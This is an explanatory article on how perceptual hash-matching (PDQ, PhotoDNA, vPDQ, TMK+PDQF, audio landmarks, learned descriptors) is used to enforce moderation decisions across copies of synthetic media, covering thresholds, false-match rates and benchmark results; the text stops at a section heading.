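# How robust is hash-matching for enforcing decisions consistently across copies of synthetic media?

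## What hash-matching is and what counts as a copy

Hash-matching recognises files that moderators have already examined. Software computes a fingerprint, a short code or vector, from the content of an image, video or audio recording and compares it with the stored fingerprints of files that moderators have judged. Platforms rely on it because users re-upload popular files too many times for moderators to watch every copy. In March 2019, a terrorist livestreamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Fewer than 200 people watched the stream on Facebook, but the company removed 1.5 million videos of the attack in the next 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload, according to figures collected in Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021).

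Platforms used hash-matching on the Christchurch video, which was real, and now also apply it to synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that AI or other digital tools have generated or materially altered. In September 2026, the British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) told platforms to have hash-matching, or something equally effective, in place by the end of that month against illegal intimate images, including AI-generated deepfakes. The appeal is consistency, since a moderator decides once and every copy gets the same treatment. How consistent a platform can be depends first on what it counts as a copy.

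### From a report to an appeal

In an invented example, someone uses AI tools to replace the voice and lip movements in a genuine recording of a mayor's speech, then posts a forty-second video in which the mayor calls off tomorrow's election. A user reports it. A moderator watches the video, concludes that it is fabricated and breaks the platform's rule on election falsehoods, and takes it down.

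The platform's software then computes a fingerprint of the video and adds it to a hash list, which stores each fingerprint with the decision attached to it. (Meta calls its lists "banks".) The list does not have to contain the video. Clegg (2022), in *Meta Launches New Content Moderation Tool*, wrote that the technology industry's shared database for terrorist content stores a hash of each image or video instead of the harmful material.

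From then on, the software fingerprints every new upload and looks for a stored fingerprint close to it. "Close" means within a threshold, the distance or similarity score at which the platform treats two fingerprints as a match. Depending on its policy, the platform can then block the upload, label it, report it or send it to a moderator. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a documentation page for the open-source moderation software Coop, describes how a platform can write rules that send matched uploads to a chosen review queue, with or without a user report. Meta's *History* of the matching tool that Coop uses lists the tool's core steps as fetching, storing, indexing, hashing, matching and recording review results.

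How far a provider can trust a match without reviewing it depends partly on whether anyone checked the original file. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which deal with intimate images shared without consent, distinguish verified hashes from unverified ones. A hash is unverified if nobody had confirmed what the file showed when its hash entered the database. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the provider should review it. After that, the provider may remove matches straight away if it has enough confidence in the technology, though moderators should still check an appropriate proportion.

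Suppose someone appeals the removal of an upload as a copy of the mayor video and wins. The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the upload was a different video, the match was wrong, and the platform should restore the post and leave the list alone. If the upload was a copy and the moderator misjudged the original, the platform must delete the entry from the list, or the entry will keep causing removals. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised this worry about Meta's banks in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Ofcom's draft includes the distinction in its rules for deleting hashes. When a moderator finds that a perceptually matched upload is harmless, that finding alone justifies deleting the hash only if the provider reasonably believes that the two hashes are exactly the same. With a looser match, the original file may still belong on the list.

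### Exact and perceptual hashes

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1. The algorithm reads a file's bytes and produces a code of fixed length, and even a small change to the bytes produces an unrelated code. In Farid's example, the MD5 hash of a text file containing his article's title begins 7b2cc72c, but with a lower-case "a" at the start of the title, it begins 6df033f2. Similar codes don't indicate similar files, so software can only check whether two codes are equal.

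An exact hash helps moderation because it will almost never confuse two different files, but it will also miss any copy in which one pixel, one frame or a line of metadata has changed. Such changes happen even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Microsoft (2009) pointed out that many online services automatically resize images when users post them. A person who saves the mayor video from one platform and posts it on another will quite likely upload a file whose bytes differ from the original.

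A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that is similar for content that looks or sounds nearly the same. For images, the software typically shrinks the picture, drops the colour and records the coarse pattern that remains. It compares two hashes by counting the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) reproduces a demonstration with PDQ, a 256-bit image hash from Meta. Compressing a picture to a fifth of its file size changed 2 bits, shrinking it changed 10, adding noise changed 14 and a narrow crop changed 18. A picture with a different structure differed by 120 bits, close to the average of 128 for two random strings. A threshold between 18 and 120 would separate the four altered copies from the different picture. One example can't establish error rates, but it shows why the method works.

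Exact hashing is still used. Farid recommends that every provider run it alongside perceptual hashing, and it is sometimes the only method a platform has for video. Under Ofcom's draft, a provider may use cryptographic matching for video where its hash set does not allow perceptual matching. Coop uses PDQ for images but MD5 for video. According to its documentation, known content "will match reliably even if it's been slightly modified", but this can be true only of images. A platform with that set-up would recognise the mayor video as long as nobody had converted it.

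### Five grades of sameness

People use "copy" for several relations between two files. It is useful to distinguish five of them, because a matching system can handle one perfectly while missing another.

An identical file has the same bytes as the one on the list. For example, someone downloads the mayor video and uploads the same file to another platform, which checks it before converting it. An exact hash is enough to match this copy. A perceptual hash will also match if the platform uses the same algorithm as the list, since the same input always gives the same output.

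A re-encoded file carries the same content in different bytes because an app has compressed it again, changed its format or reduced its resolution. A viewer might notice a slight blur. Exact hashing can't match such a file to the original, and perceptual hashing exists largely to solve this problem. There is good evidence that it works for still images. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large open image dataset, describes a search for duplicates using a 64-bit perceptual hash. Images whose hashes differed by 2 bits were visually indistinguishable copies, apart from compression or other minor pixel changes. At 4 bits, the search still found re-encodings of the same image, with small differences in resolution or colour.

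An edited near-duplicate is a file made from another by edits that leave it recognisably the same picture, clip or recording. The mayor video, for example, might gain a caption and a border, or be cropped at the sides to fit a phone screen. A person would recognise it at once, but software might not, depending on the edit. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) rates perceptual hashes highly on everyday changes, such as a new format or a small added logo, but warns that an edited image can still look similar to a person and escape every hash function then known. *MONET* lists mirror-image flips, large crops and colour shifts as changes that defeat its simple hash. It therefore adds a second pass with a learned descriptor, which is a fingerprint produced by a neural network, usually as a vector of numbers.

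There is no agreed point at which an edited copy stops counting as a copy. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media files come from, defines a fingerprint as something that identifies content "or near duplicates of it" (quoted in Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*), but doesn't specify how near. In practice, each platform decides by setting a numerical threshold for a match.

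A file, or part of one, can also appear inside another. Ten seconds of the mayor might appear in a half-hour compilation, or the whole clip might play in a corner of the screen while a commentator talks over it. Ofcom says that hashing covers whole files and cannot pick out a component. This is true of a single image, but Farid describes a way to match part of a video. The software stores a sequence of frame hashes and searches for the longest run that two videos share. This would find the ten seconds in the compilation. It would probably miss the clip in the corner, because the commentator's studio fills most of every frame and the frame hashes no longer resemble the listed ones.

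The fifth relation is a new generation showing the same scene. Suppose a video of the mayor at a lectern falsely calling off the election already exists, and somebody asks a video generator for the same scene. The new video shows the same person telling the same lie, but contains nothing from the old file. It is not a copy under any of the definitions above, so a matching system that ignores it is working as designed. Ofcom gives the example that two very different pictures of one hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may. Some neural networks do group pictures by what they show, but Kazempourradi and colleagues note that such a network may match different photographs of the same object. A platform that matched this broadly would start to catch genuine footage of the mayor at that lectern.

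### Is it a copy, is it synthetic, does it break a rule?

These are three separate questions, and hash-matching determines only whether an upload is a copy. The moderator answered the other two once, for the original post. A match lets the platform reuse those answers, but they do not always apply to the new upload.

If an upload is an identical or re-encoded copy of a file already judged synthetic, that judgment applies to it too. But the fake mayor video was made from a real recording, and the two show the same room, clothes and gestures, differing only in the mouth. The real recording may well fall within the visual fingerprint's matching threshold, and the system would then automatically label it "altered with AI". A fingerprint doesn't indicate whether a file is fake; software matched copies of the Christchurch footage, which was genuine, in the same way.

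The software also doesn't measure whether a post breaks a rule. It computes the fingerprint from the media file alone, without considering the caption, the account or the purpose. A fact-checker who posts the mayor video under the heading "This is fake" uploads the same file as a person trying to keep voters at home.

Three other techniques are easy to confuse with hash-matching. An AI-content classifier can assess a file that nobody has seen before, but it only estimates, from the file's features, whether AI made it. Provenance metadata is a record of origin and edits attached to the file, which under C2PA carries a cryptographic signature. Kazempourradi and colleagues observe that re-encoding, a screenshot or a platform's own upload process strips or invalidates that record. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that even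 validated provenance does not prove the content true. A watermark is a hidden signal embedded in a file before release and later read by software, so a platform cannot use it to identify files that never received one. A fingerprint needs no such preparation, but it can only recognise content that is already on a list.

### Where the method came from

Large-scale perceptual matching of images grew out of the fight against child sexual abuse material. On 15 December 2009, Microsoft announced that it was donating PhotoDNA, an image hash, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. Unlike earlier hashes, PhotoDNA could still match an image after resizing or similar changes. Farid, who helped develop it, records that Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. YouTube had introduced a similar system for copyrighted video and audio, Content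 ID, in 2007.

In August 2019 Facebook released the code for PDQ and a companion for video, TMK+PDQF. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, Davis and Rosen (2019) acknowledged a debt to pHash, an older public algorithm, and said that smaller developers and non-profits could now use the tools. Two years later Apple announced NeuralHash, which uses a neural network, and planned to run it on customers' own devices. Apple said in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) that a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white version of a photo would receive the same hash as the original. Critics objected on privacy grounds, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, CNN reported in *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022).

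PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all began as tools against child abuse imagery, where a copy of a prohibited image almost always breaks the rules, whatever the surrounding post says. For a faked political speech, a match isn't enough to establish a violation, because the verdict can depend on the surrounding post.

### Missed copies and wrong matches

Hash-matching can fail by missing a true copy or by matching something that isn't a copy. Missed copies are harder to notice because the software raises no alert. In its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), Ofcom expects providers to look for them in user reports and complaints, and in samples of content the software did not flag. The usual measure is the detection rate, the share of true copies that the software matches at a stated threshold.

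When a match is wrong, an unrelated video is removed or labelled as a fake, and its uploader may notice and appeal. The uploader may also lose access to the service or income from the post, and Ofcom tells providers to weigh both losses. Specialists call it a collision when two different pieces of content have matching fingerprints, and they measure the risk by the pair-level false-match rate, the chance that one unrelated upload matches one given entry in the list. Each upload is compared with every entry, so the risk of a wrong match grows with the list, as Kazempourradi and colleagues point out.

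A more tolerant matching threshold finds more altered copies but also wrongly matches more unrelated files. *MONET* reports that as the allowed distance between hashes increased, unrelated images with a similar overall layout began to appear among the true duplicates. Ofcom's draft asks each provider to choose its own setting to balance these errors, keep a written record of how it did so, and review the result at least every six months.

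## How image, video and audio fingerprints are computed and compared

The differences a matching threshold tolerates depend on what the fingerprint records. Two noticeably different files can still match if the software discarded the difference before computing the fingerprint. PDQ, Meta's image hash, is the clearest example because its source code is public and Meta's video fingerprints build on it.

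### PDQ, step by step

MTRNord's *pdq_hasher.go* is a Go version of Meta's program. It converts a picture's colours to brightness, weighting green at 59%, red at 30% and blue at 11%. It then blurs the picture and samples it down to 64 by 64 cells, whatever its original shape. If the picture was 1,024 pixels square, each cell averages a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

A discrete cosine transform then describes the small square as a mixture of wave patterns, from one broad change between light and dark to fine ripples, and gives a number for the strength of each. PDQ keeps 256 of these numbers, one for each combination of the 16 broadest waves across the picture and the 16 broadest down it. The finest of these waves goes from light to dark and back eight times across the width, so small details have little effect on the numbers. PDQ also leaves out the number for average brightness, so brightening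 the whole picture evenly changes none of the 256 numbers, as long as no part reaches pure white.

In the last step, the software finds the median of the 256 numbers and writes 1 for each number above it and 0 for the rest. The table shows this step with eight invented numbers.

| Picture | Wave strengths | Median | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41, −12, 7, −30, 18, −3, −22, 9 | 2 | 10101001 | 0 |
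| Compressed copy | 39, −11, 2, −31, 17, 4, −20, 8 | 3 | 10001101 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 14, 20, −8, −33, 25, 12, −27, −2 | 5 | 11001100 | 4 |

Compression changed every number slightly, but only the third and sixth, which were close to the median, crossed it. The Hamming distance between the original and its copy is therefore 2. The unrelated picture differs in half of its bits, which is the average expected by chance.

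The two changed bits in the copy come as a pair because half of the numbers always lie above the median. When one number drops below the median, another has to rise above it, so the distance between two PDQ hashes is nearly always even. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ on Australian police files in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* and found no distance of 1 among images they had converted to another format.

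This also explains why two slightly different thresholds are quoted. *PDQ* (MatthewSH, 2026) quotes Meta's instructions, which recommend treating two hashes as a match at a distance of 31 or less. Dalins and colleagues give the developers' figure as 30. Odd distances hardly occur, so the two settings produce almost the same matches, and both allow about 12% of the bits to differ. Meta's technical paper, quoted in *gopdq* (haileyok, 2026), leaves the choice of threshold to the system's designer and reports good results with "30, 20, or less".

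PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100. To compute it, the software adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring cells of the 64 by 64 square, ignoring the smallest ones. A black frame or a blank wall scores near zero. The wave strengths of such a picture all lie close to the median, so slight noise can flip many bits of its hash. Meta recommends discarding any hash with a quality score of 49 or less.

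haileyok warns that different image-resizing libraries can lead to slightly different PDQ hashes, so two platforms may compute different hashes for the same file. The matching threshold has to allow for that difference as well as any edits. PDQ software can also compute hashes for quarter-turned and mirrored versions of a picture by rearranging the same 256 numbers and changing some of their signs. This helps with flipped copies, but Dalins and colleagues point out that the extra hashes slow down searches and create more chances for false matches.

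### What is public about PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Much less is public about PhotoDNA. Microsoft gives the code only to organisations that sign a licence, and most of those that use it deal directly with child abuse material. Microsoft has described the method only in outline. The software converts an image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and gives each square a number. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* groups PhotoDNA with older hashes that also work on squares, rather than with hashes like PDQ that work on spatial frequencies.

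Farid does not publish PhotoDNA's details either, but he works through a simple grid-based hash. He divides a picture into a 6 by 6 grid of blocks and records how sharply the brightness changes within each one. He then compares two pictures by measuring the straight-line distance between their sets of 36 numbers. The average colour of each block would make a poor hash, because a change of tint alters the values and two different landscapes with blue sky above green hills can have similar ones. With the brightness hash, ten versions of a photograph of a welder, some heavily distorted, were all closer to the original than two unrelated pictures were to each other.

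However, the blocks stay in fixed positions, so cropping moves the welder into different blocks. This would fit the results of Steinebach's tests of the real system in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024), where it withstood compression well but had limited tolerance for cropping. Steinebach also noted that little detailed information about its performance had been available.

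NeuralHash, Apple's fingerprinting method for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), uses a neural network instead of hand-designed measurements. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021), the network was trained on pairs of images. Some pairs contained an original and an altered version that people would see as the same picture, and others contained an original and a different picture. The trained network turns an image into a long row of numbers. Apple's software then reduces the row to bits, each recording which side of a dividing plane the row falls on.

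PhotoDNA and PDQ give similar pictures similar hashes, but Apple designed NeuralHash to give them the same hash. Farid explains that this allowed Apple to plan an encrypted comparison that would reveal nothing about a picture unless it matched. Because the hashes must be identical, there is no threshold to loosen, and a copy whose hash differs by one bit is missed. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* recounts how a pseudonymous developer found the algorithm in Apple's software and reverse-engineered it, which allows outsiders to study it.

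### Learned descriptors

A platform can also store a network's row of numbers without reducing it to bits. Learned descriptors usually take this form, which preserves finer differences than a hash does.

SSCD is a descriptor designed for finding copies. Its developers used contrastive learning, in which software makes edited versions of a picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and training pulls their descriptors together while pushing those of other pictures away. Nobody has to label the pictures, because the software makes the copies. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, SSCD combines heavy editing with entropy regularisation, an extra training term that spreads unrelated descriptors apart.

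The Image Similarity Challenge of 2021 was a contest to find edited copies among a million reference images. The winning descriptor also came from contrastive training. The system added a large memory bank of descriptors from earlier training steps, so the network could compare each picture with many more examples. It also subtracted from each descriptor part of what it shared with the most similar unrelated pictures, which made similar pictures easier to tell apart.

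DINOv2 is a general-purpose image network that was not trained specifically to find copies. Its descriptor mainly reflects what a picture shows. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that this helps it match copies with heavy geometric changes, although, as mentioned above, it sometimes also matches different photographs of the same object.

Software usually compares descriptors by cosine similarity, which measures whether two rows of numbers point in the same direction. For descriptors A and B, the formula is

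cos θ = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two rows. For A = (3, 4) and B = (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each row has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For A and C = (4, −3), the top line is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A higher score means a closer match, unlike Hamming distance, where lower is closer.

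Descriptors take more space to store and longer to compare than hashes. In *Perceptual Hashing Using Pretrained Vision Transformers*, De Geest, De Smet and colleagues measured the difference on a desktop computer with 50,000 images. They compared pHash, the older hash that PDQ is based on, with a 768-number descriptor from CLIP, another general-purpose network.

| For 50,000 images | pHash | CLIP descriptor |
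|---|---|---|
| Storage | 0.78 MB | 86.63 MB |
| Time to compute all fingerprints | 13 min 10 s | 31 min 39 s |
| Time to calculate similarities | 0.01 s | 0.2 s |

Computing the descriptors took only 2.4 times as long, but storing them took about 110 times the space. At that size, a list of ten million images would need about 17 gigabytes, compared with 320 megabytes for PDQ hashes. The ratio for SSCD or DINOv2 depends on descriptor length, but several hundred decimal numbers will take up far more space than a 256-bit hash. Some developers compromise by converting descriptors into bits. DINOHash, for example, is a 96-bit hash made from a retrained DINOv2.

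### Video: many hashes or one code

Meta's two perceptual methods for video, vPDQ and TMK+PDQF, apply PDQ's measurements to individual frames and do not use the audio, but they handle time differently.

According to *Python bindings for Facebook VPDQ hash*, a documentation page on PyPI, vPDQ takes a frame from a video at regular intervals, such as once a second, and computes a PDQ hash for each. It can skip frames that hardly differ from the last one it kept. To compare two videos, it checks each frame of one against all frames of the other, ignoring low-quality frames, and calculates the share of each video that appears in the other. In the page's example settings, a match requires 80% of the listed video to appear in the upload but no minimum share of the upload to come from the listed video, so an upload can match regardless of how much other material it contains.

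At one frame per second, the 42-second fabricated video of the mayor would yield 42 hashes, and a half-hour compilation would yield 1,800. Suppose the camera angle keeps changing, so that each frame resembles only its own counterpart. If the compilation contains the whole clip, the software finds all 42 listed frames and reports a match, although the clip makes up only about 2% of the compilation. If it contains ten seconds of the clip, the software finds about 10 of the 42 frames, or 24%. Under the example settings, the software would not report a match, and the platform would have to lower the required share to catch it.

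The software treats the frames as an unordered "bag of hashes", so rearranging the scenes doesn't affect the match. The drawback is that if the camera doesn't move and the mayor stands at a lectern throughout, any frame may resemble all the others, and ten seconds of footage could then match the entire clip. Farid's method, which searches for the longest shared run of frames, does take order into account, but rearranging the scenes would break up the run.

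TMK+PDQF condenses a whole video into one code of fixed size. The TMK part, short for Temporal Matching Kernel, handles time. Facebook was using TMK+PDQF at production scale by August 2019, according to *LAMV is being used at Facebook to detect harmful content* (2019), a notice from AImageLab, the laboratory that helped develop it.

As Dalins and colleagues describe it, the software converts the video to 15 frames per second and runs PDQ on each frame, but keeps the 256 wave strengths instead of converting them to bits. It averages these strengths over all the frames to produce a one-kilobyte summary, which contains no information about the order of the frames. It then computes another 256 kilobytes of averages, weighting the frames by sine and cosine waves that rise and fall over time. A frame at the crest of a wave counts heavily and a frame in a trough counts negatively, so moving a scene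 from the beginning to the end changes the result.

The software first calculates the cosine similarity of the short summaries. If it is at least 0.7, the threshold the developers recommend, the software then compares the longer sets of averages, which must also score at least 0.7.

Each TMK+PDQF code takes up 258 kilobytes, whether the video lasts 42 seconds or three hours. The mayor video's 42 vPDQ hashes would need little more than one kilobyte. At one frame per second, a video would have to run for over two hours before its vPDQ hashes took up as much space as a TMK+PDQF code. TMK+PDQF codes are easier to search, however, because they all have the same length. According to the vPDQ documentation, lookup time can stay nearly constant as a list of TMK+PDQF codes grows. With vPDQ, the software has to compare frames video by video or use a preliminary filter that may discard true matches.

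TMK+PDQF assumes that the copy is as long as the original. A ten-second clip of the mayor contributes almost nothing to the average of a half-hour compilation. Dalins and colleagues saw recognition fall sharply when they added even a five-second title screen to the start of a video.

A platform that relies on other companies' hash lists may be unable to search for single frames of a video. Facebook's *Get Started with ThreatExchange*, a guide to the company's service for exchanging such data, names MD5 and TMK+PDQF as the common fingerprints for video. MD5 is an exact hash and TMK+PDQF is a set of averages. Nobody can recover the frame hashes from either, so the recipient would need the original video.

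### Audio: landmarks and learned segments

vPDQ and TMK+PDQF don't cover the soundtrack, which contains the mayor's altered voice. An audio fingerprint does, and it can also find copies whose pictures have changed. Farid suggests that audio hashing would have helped with the many variants of the Christchurch video that looked different but sounded similar.

Audio fingerprinting usually starts with a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) describes the method published by the developers of Shazam, an app that identifies music. The method keeps only the spectrogram's peaks, the points stronger than everything around them. Peaks tend to survive background noise, and when two sounds play at once, most of the peaks of both remain. A commentator who talks over a recorded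 speech adds new peaks but leaves many of the old ones in place.

Software typically pairs neighbouring peaks into "landmarks", each consisting of the peaks' two frequencies and the time between them. A landmark is the same wherever it occurs in a recording, and is short enough that a few seconds of sound contain many complete ones.

To find an excerpt, the software checks whether the landmarks shared by two files have the same spacing in time. Suppose the recording on the hash list has certain landmarks at 3, 5 and 9 seconds, and the same landmarks appear in a long compilation at 603, 605 and 609 seconds. All three are shifted by 600 seconds, which is strong evidence that the compilation contains the recording and shows where. An unrelated file might share three landmarks by accident, but they would probably be shifted by different amounts, say 112, 347 and 20 seconds. A real system compares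 many landmarks and looks for a shift that a large number of them share.

Video matching can use the same idea. Kazempourradi and colleagues report that the most successful systems for finding copied segments in the 2023 Video Similarity Challenge combined learned descriptors of single frames with alignment in time.

Chromaprint is an open-source fingerprint designed mainly for identifying music files. It groups frequencies by the twelve notes of the musical scale, ignoring the octave, and turns the changing balance between the notes into a series of short binary codes. To compare two recordings, software lines up their codes and counts the differing bits, the Hamming distance. The audio part of ISCC, an open fingerprint standard for several kinds of media, builds on Chromaprint.

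Neural audio fingerprinting uses contrastive learning to train a network to give a short segment of sound and its degraded copy similar descriptors. Each recording becomes a sequence of descriptors, and a run of close matches in the right order identifies an excerpt from that recording.

All of these methods identify a particular recording, not the words or the speaker. If the mayor read the same sentence aloud twice, the pauses and pitch would differ, and most landmarks would not line up. A platform that has listed the fake audio will therefore miss a new recording in which the same cloned voice repeats the message. Speech-to-text software can recognise the words and a voice model can recognise the speaker, but both would also match material that is not a copy.

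If the forger replaced the whole soundtrack, an audio fingerprint can distinguish the fake speech from the genuine speech, which a fingerprint of the picture cannot do. But if the forger changed only one sentence, most of the audio landmarks will still match the genuine recording.

Music apps and platforms also have to treat weak matches differently. Saadatpanah and colleagues point out that an app can assume the user is playing a known song, and a wrong guess does no harm. Nearly all uploads to a platform are absent from the list, so its software has to reject weak matches much more readily.

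### What each design discards

A fingerprint tolerates an edit that changes only information the software discards or barely records. The table shows what the designs imply about tolerance to edits.

| Method | Mostly discards | Should tolerate | More likely to fail on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | colour, overall brightness, fine detail, the picture's proportions | compression, resizing, even brightening | cropping, rotation, large overlays |
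| Learned descriptor | differences that training taught the network to ignore | edits similar to those used in training | edits unlike those used in training |
| vPDQ | sound, order of frames | rearranged scenes, added footage | any edit that defeats PDQ in most frames |
| TMK+PDQF | sound, individual frames | compression, change of format | added or removed footage, cropping |
| Audio landmarks | everything except spectral peaks, position within the file | background noise, excerpts | changes of speed or pitch |
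| Chromaprint | octave, fine detail of the sound | compression, change of format | changes of speed or pitch |

PDQ handles cropping poorly because its hash depends on where light and dark areas sit in the image. After a crop, the remaining content stretches to fill the 64 by 64 square, which shifts those areas relative to all the cosine waves used to compute the hash. A small caption usually changes the hash less because the rest of the picture stays in place. Speeding up audio causes a similar problem to cropping because it raises every frequency and shortens every gap between peaks, which changes the landmarks.

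Anyone with the code for a hand-designed method can largely work out in advance which edits it will tolerate. This is harder with a learned descriptor, because its tolerance comes from the training examples and nobody can determine it from the network's structure. A network trained on thousands of rotated copies will probably recognise another, but only testing can show how it handles an edit its developers left out of the training data.

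Because of the same losses, the genuine recording of the mayor may match the fabricated one. In a wide shot, the mouth might cover only a few of PDQ's 4,096 cells, so new lip movements barely alter the 256 wave strengths and change few bits.

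## False matches that happen by accident

A platform could tighten its threshold until the genuine recording of the mayor no longer matched the fabricated one, but it would then miss more true copies of the fake. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured this trade-off for PhotoDNA in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, using 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. When they allowed a distance of up to 150 between two hashes, the software missed 24.1% of the duplicates and wrongly matched one pair of different pictures. At a distance of up to 175, it missed 17.8% and wrongly matched 32 pairs. A platform would probably count fewer misses, because the study's duplicates included some separate shots of a person in nearly the same pose.

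A threshold can avoid both missed copies and false matches only if every true copy is closer to its original than any unrelated picture is. This was not the case in *MONET*, where the perceptual hashes of flipped and cropped copies could be as far from the original's as those of unrelated images. With SSCD, the learned descriptor used in the second pass, the dataset's builders counted a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more as a match. SSCD's developers recommend that threshold because 90% of the matches it produced on a test collection were correct. An error rate of one in ten is tolerable when removing duplicates from training data, but too high for a platform removing people's posts.

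### Why random bits are not the problem

If unrelated pictures had random 256-bit hashes, the distances between them would average 128 bits, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. PDQ's usual threshold of 31 bits is 12 standard deviations below that average. Two random hashes would fall within it about once in 10³⁷ comparisons, which is so rare that no platform would see a false match.

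Real pictures fit this model on average but not at the extremes. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The PDQ hashes differed in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2. With random bits, the closest of these 50 million pairs should have differed by about 84 bits, but it differed by 10. That pair may have been two versions of one photograph, since the researchers had removed only files with identical bytes. Even so, an average of 128 bits doesn't rule out very close pairs.

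Shared content also makes the hashes of different pictures more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every picture, the average PDQ distance between unrelated pictures fell from 128 bits to 123. For Blockhash, another 256-bit hash, it fell from 126 to 84. A meme frame or a news channel's banner could have a similar effect. Hashes that record very little information are much more prone to accidental matches. A 44-bit hash based only on colours produced three groups of more than 20,000 photographs in which every photograph had the same hash.

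### The arithmetic of scale

If a hash list has N entries and each comparison has a probability p of producing a false match, each upload will produce N × p false matches on average. The table applies this to a platform that receives 100 million uploads a day.

| Entries in the list | Pair-level rate | False matches per upload | False matches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 100,000 |
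| 10 million | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 100 million |
| 10 million | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 10 million | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | 100,000 |

If each comparison between an upload and a list entry has a one in ten million chance of a false match, a list of ten million entries produces an average of one false match per upload. To keep that average constant as its list grows a thousandfold, a platform needs a per-comparison rate a thousand times lower.

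The number of wrongly matched uploads can be smaller than the number of false matches. If the list holds fifty versions of one picture, a single upload may falsely match all fifty. The risk is also uneven, because most uploads resemble nothing on the list, while a person who posts in a popular meme format may run into false matches repeatedly.

The share of matches that are wrong also depends on how common true copies are. Suppose 50,000 of the day's 100 million uploads are true copies and the software detects 60% of them. With the 10,000-entry list, moderators would receive 30,000 correct matches and up to 100,000 false ones, so more than three-quarters of the matches could be wrong.

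Published tests are too small to confirm the false-match rates that a large list needs. *Needle In A Haystack, Fast*, a 2022 benchmark, used databases of up to 25,000 images. Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds using a list of 98,985 images and 27,684 test pictures, which gives about 2.7 billion pairs. They report a rate only when it implies at least five false matches among those pairs. A rate of 10⁻⁹ implies only about three, so their measurements stop at 10⁻⁸.

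### Near-copies of listed pictures

Three employees of Original Pictures Technologies, a company that develops content-provenance software, wrote that October 2026 benchmark. They state that the company developed none of the methods they tested. Their list contained product photographs from Amazon listings. To set the thresholds, they searched the list for many altered versions of 1,514 photographs of products that were not on it, so any match was false.

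Each method's threshold was set using half of these photographs, so that about 1% of the altered pictures matched something on the list. In the other half, between 0.2% and 1.3% of the pictures matched. The thresholds therefore worked about as intended on new pictures of the same kind.

However, Kazempourradi and colleagues had first removed near-copies from the test. Sellers reuse designs, so a catalogue may show the same artwork on several phone cases or the same ring with different stones. When the researchers left these pictures in and counted matches between them as false, they had to set much stricter thresholds to keep false matches at 1%, and they detected far fewer altered true copies.

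| Method | Detection rate, near-copies removed | Detection rate, near-copies counted as false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the Image Similarity Challenge | 76.2% | 21.3% |
| SSCD | 72.5% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 (larger version) | 65.3% | 20.1% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 21.4% |
| pHash, 256 bits | 49.4% | 0% |

Nine of the ten methods in this comparison ended up between 17% and 24%. The tenth, 256-bit pHash, fell to zero because no usable threshold remained. The treatment of near-copies therefore mattered more than the choice of method.

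A product catalogue is probably an extreme case, but the left-hand figures may be too favourable. The researchers used PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2 themselves to identify near-copies, and removed a pair from the test if any one of the three rated it similar enough. This removed many of the pairs those methods were most likely to confuse. When the researchers required two of the three to agree before removing a pair, SSCD's detection rate fell to 60.1% and PDQ's to 47.6%.

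Audio and video had the same problem. Some recordings in the music collection appeared under two track numbers, and counting matches between those duplicates as false lowered Chromaprint's detection rate from 70.4% to 36.4%. The video clips came largely from a few films, and clips from one film look alike. Thresholds meant to falsely match 1% of unlisted clips matched between 3.2% and 6.8% of new ones. Those thresholds were based on only 20 source clips, so the video figures are rough.

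Kazempourradi and colleagues expected a second, geometric check to reduce accidental matches. Software looks for distinctive points, such as corners, in the upload and the stored original, then counts how many line up after a single shift, rotation or change of perspective. An unrelated picture with a similar overall layout should have few points that line up.

With false matches held to the same limit, the smaller version of DINOv2 detected 61.2% of altered copies without the check and 60.9% with it, so the check brought no gain. A fixed requirement of 12 aligned points reduced false matches from 180 to 104 among 26,820 test pictures, and detection fell only to 60.4%. Removing every false match from the pictures used to set the thresholds required 278 aligned points, which lowered detection to 20.6%. Many of the remaining false matches were near-copies, whose points line up because they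 contain the same artwork.

### What the vendors' claims rest on

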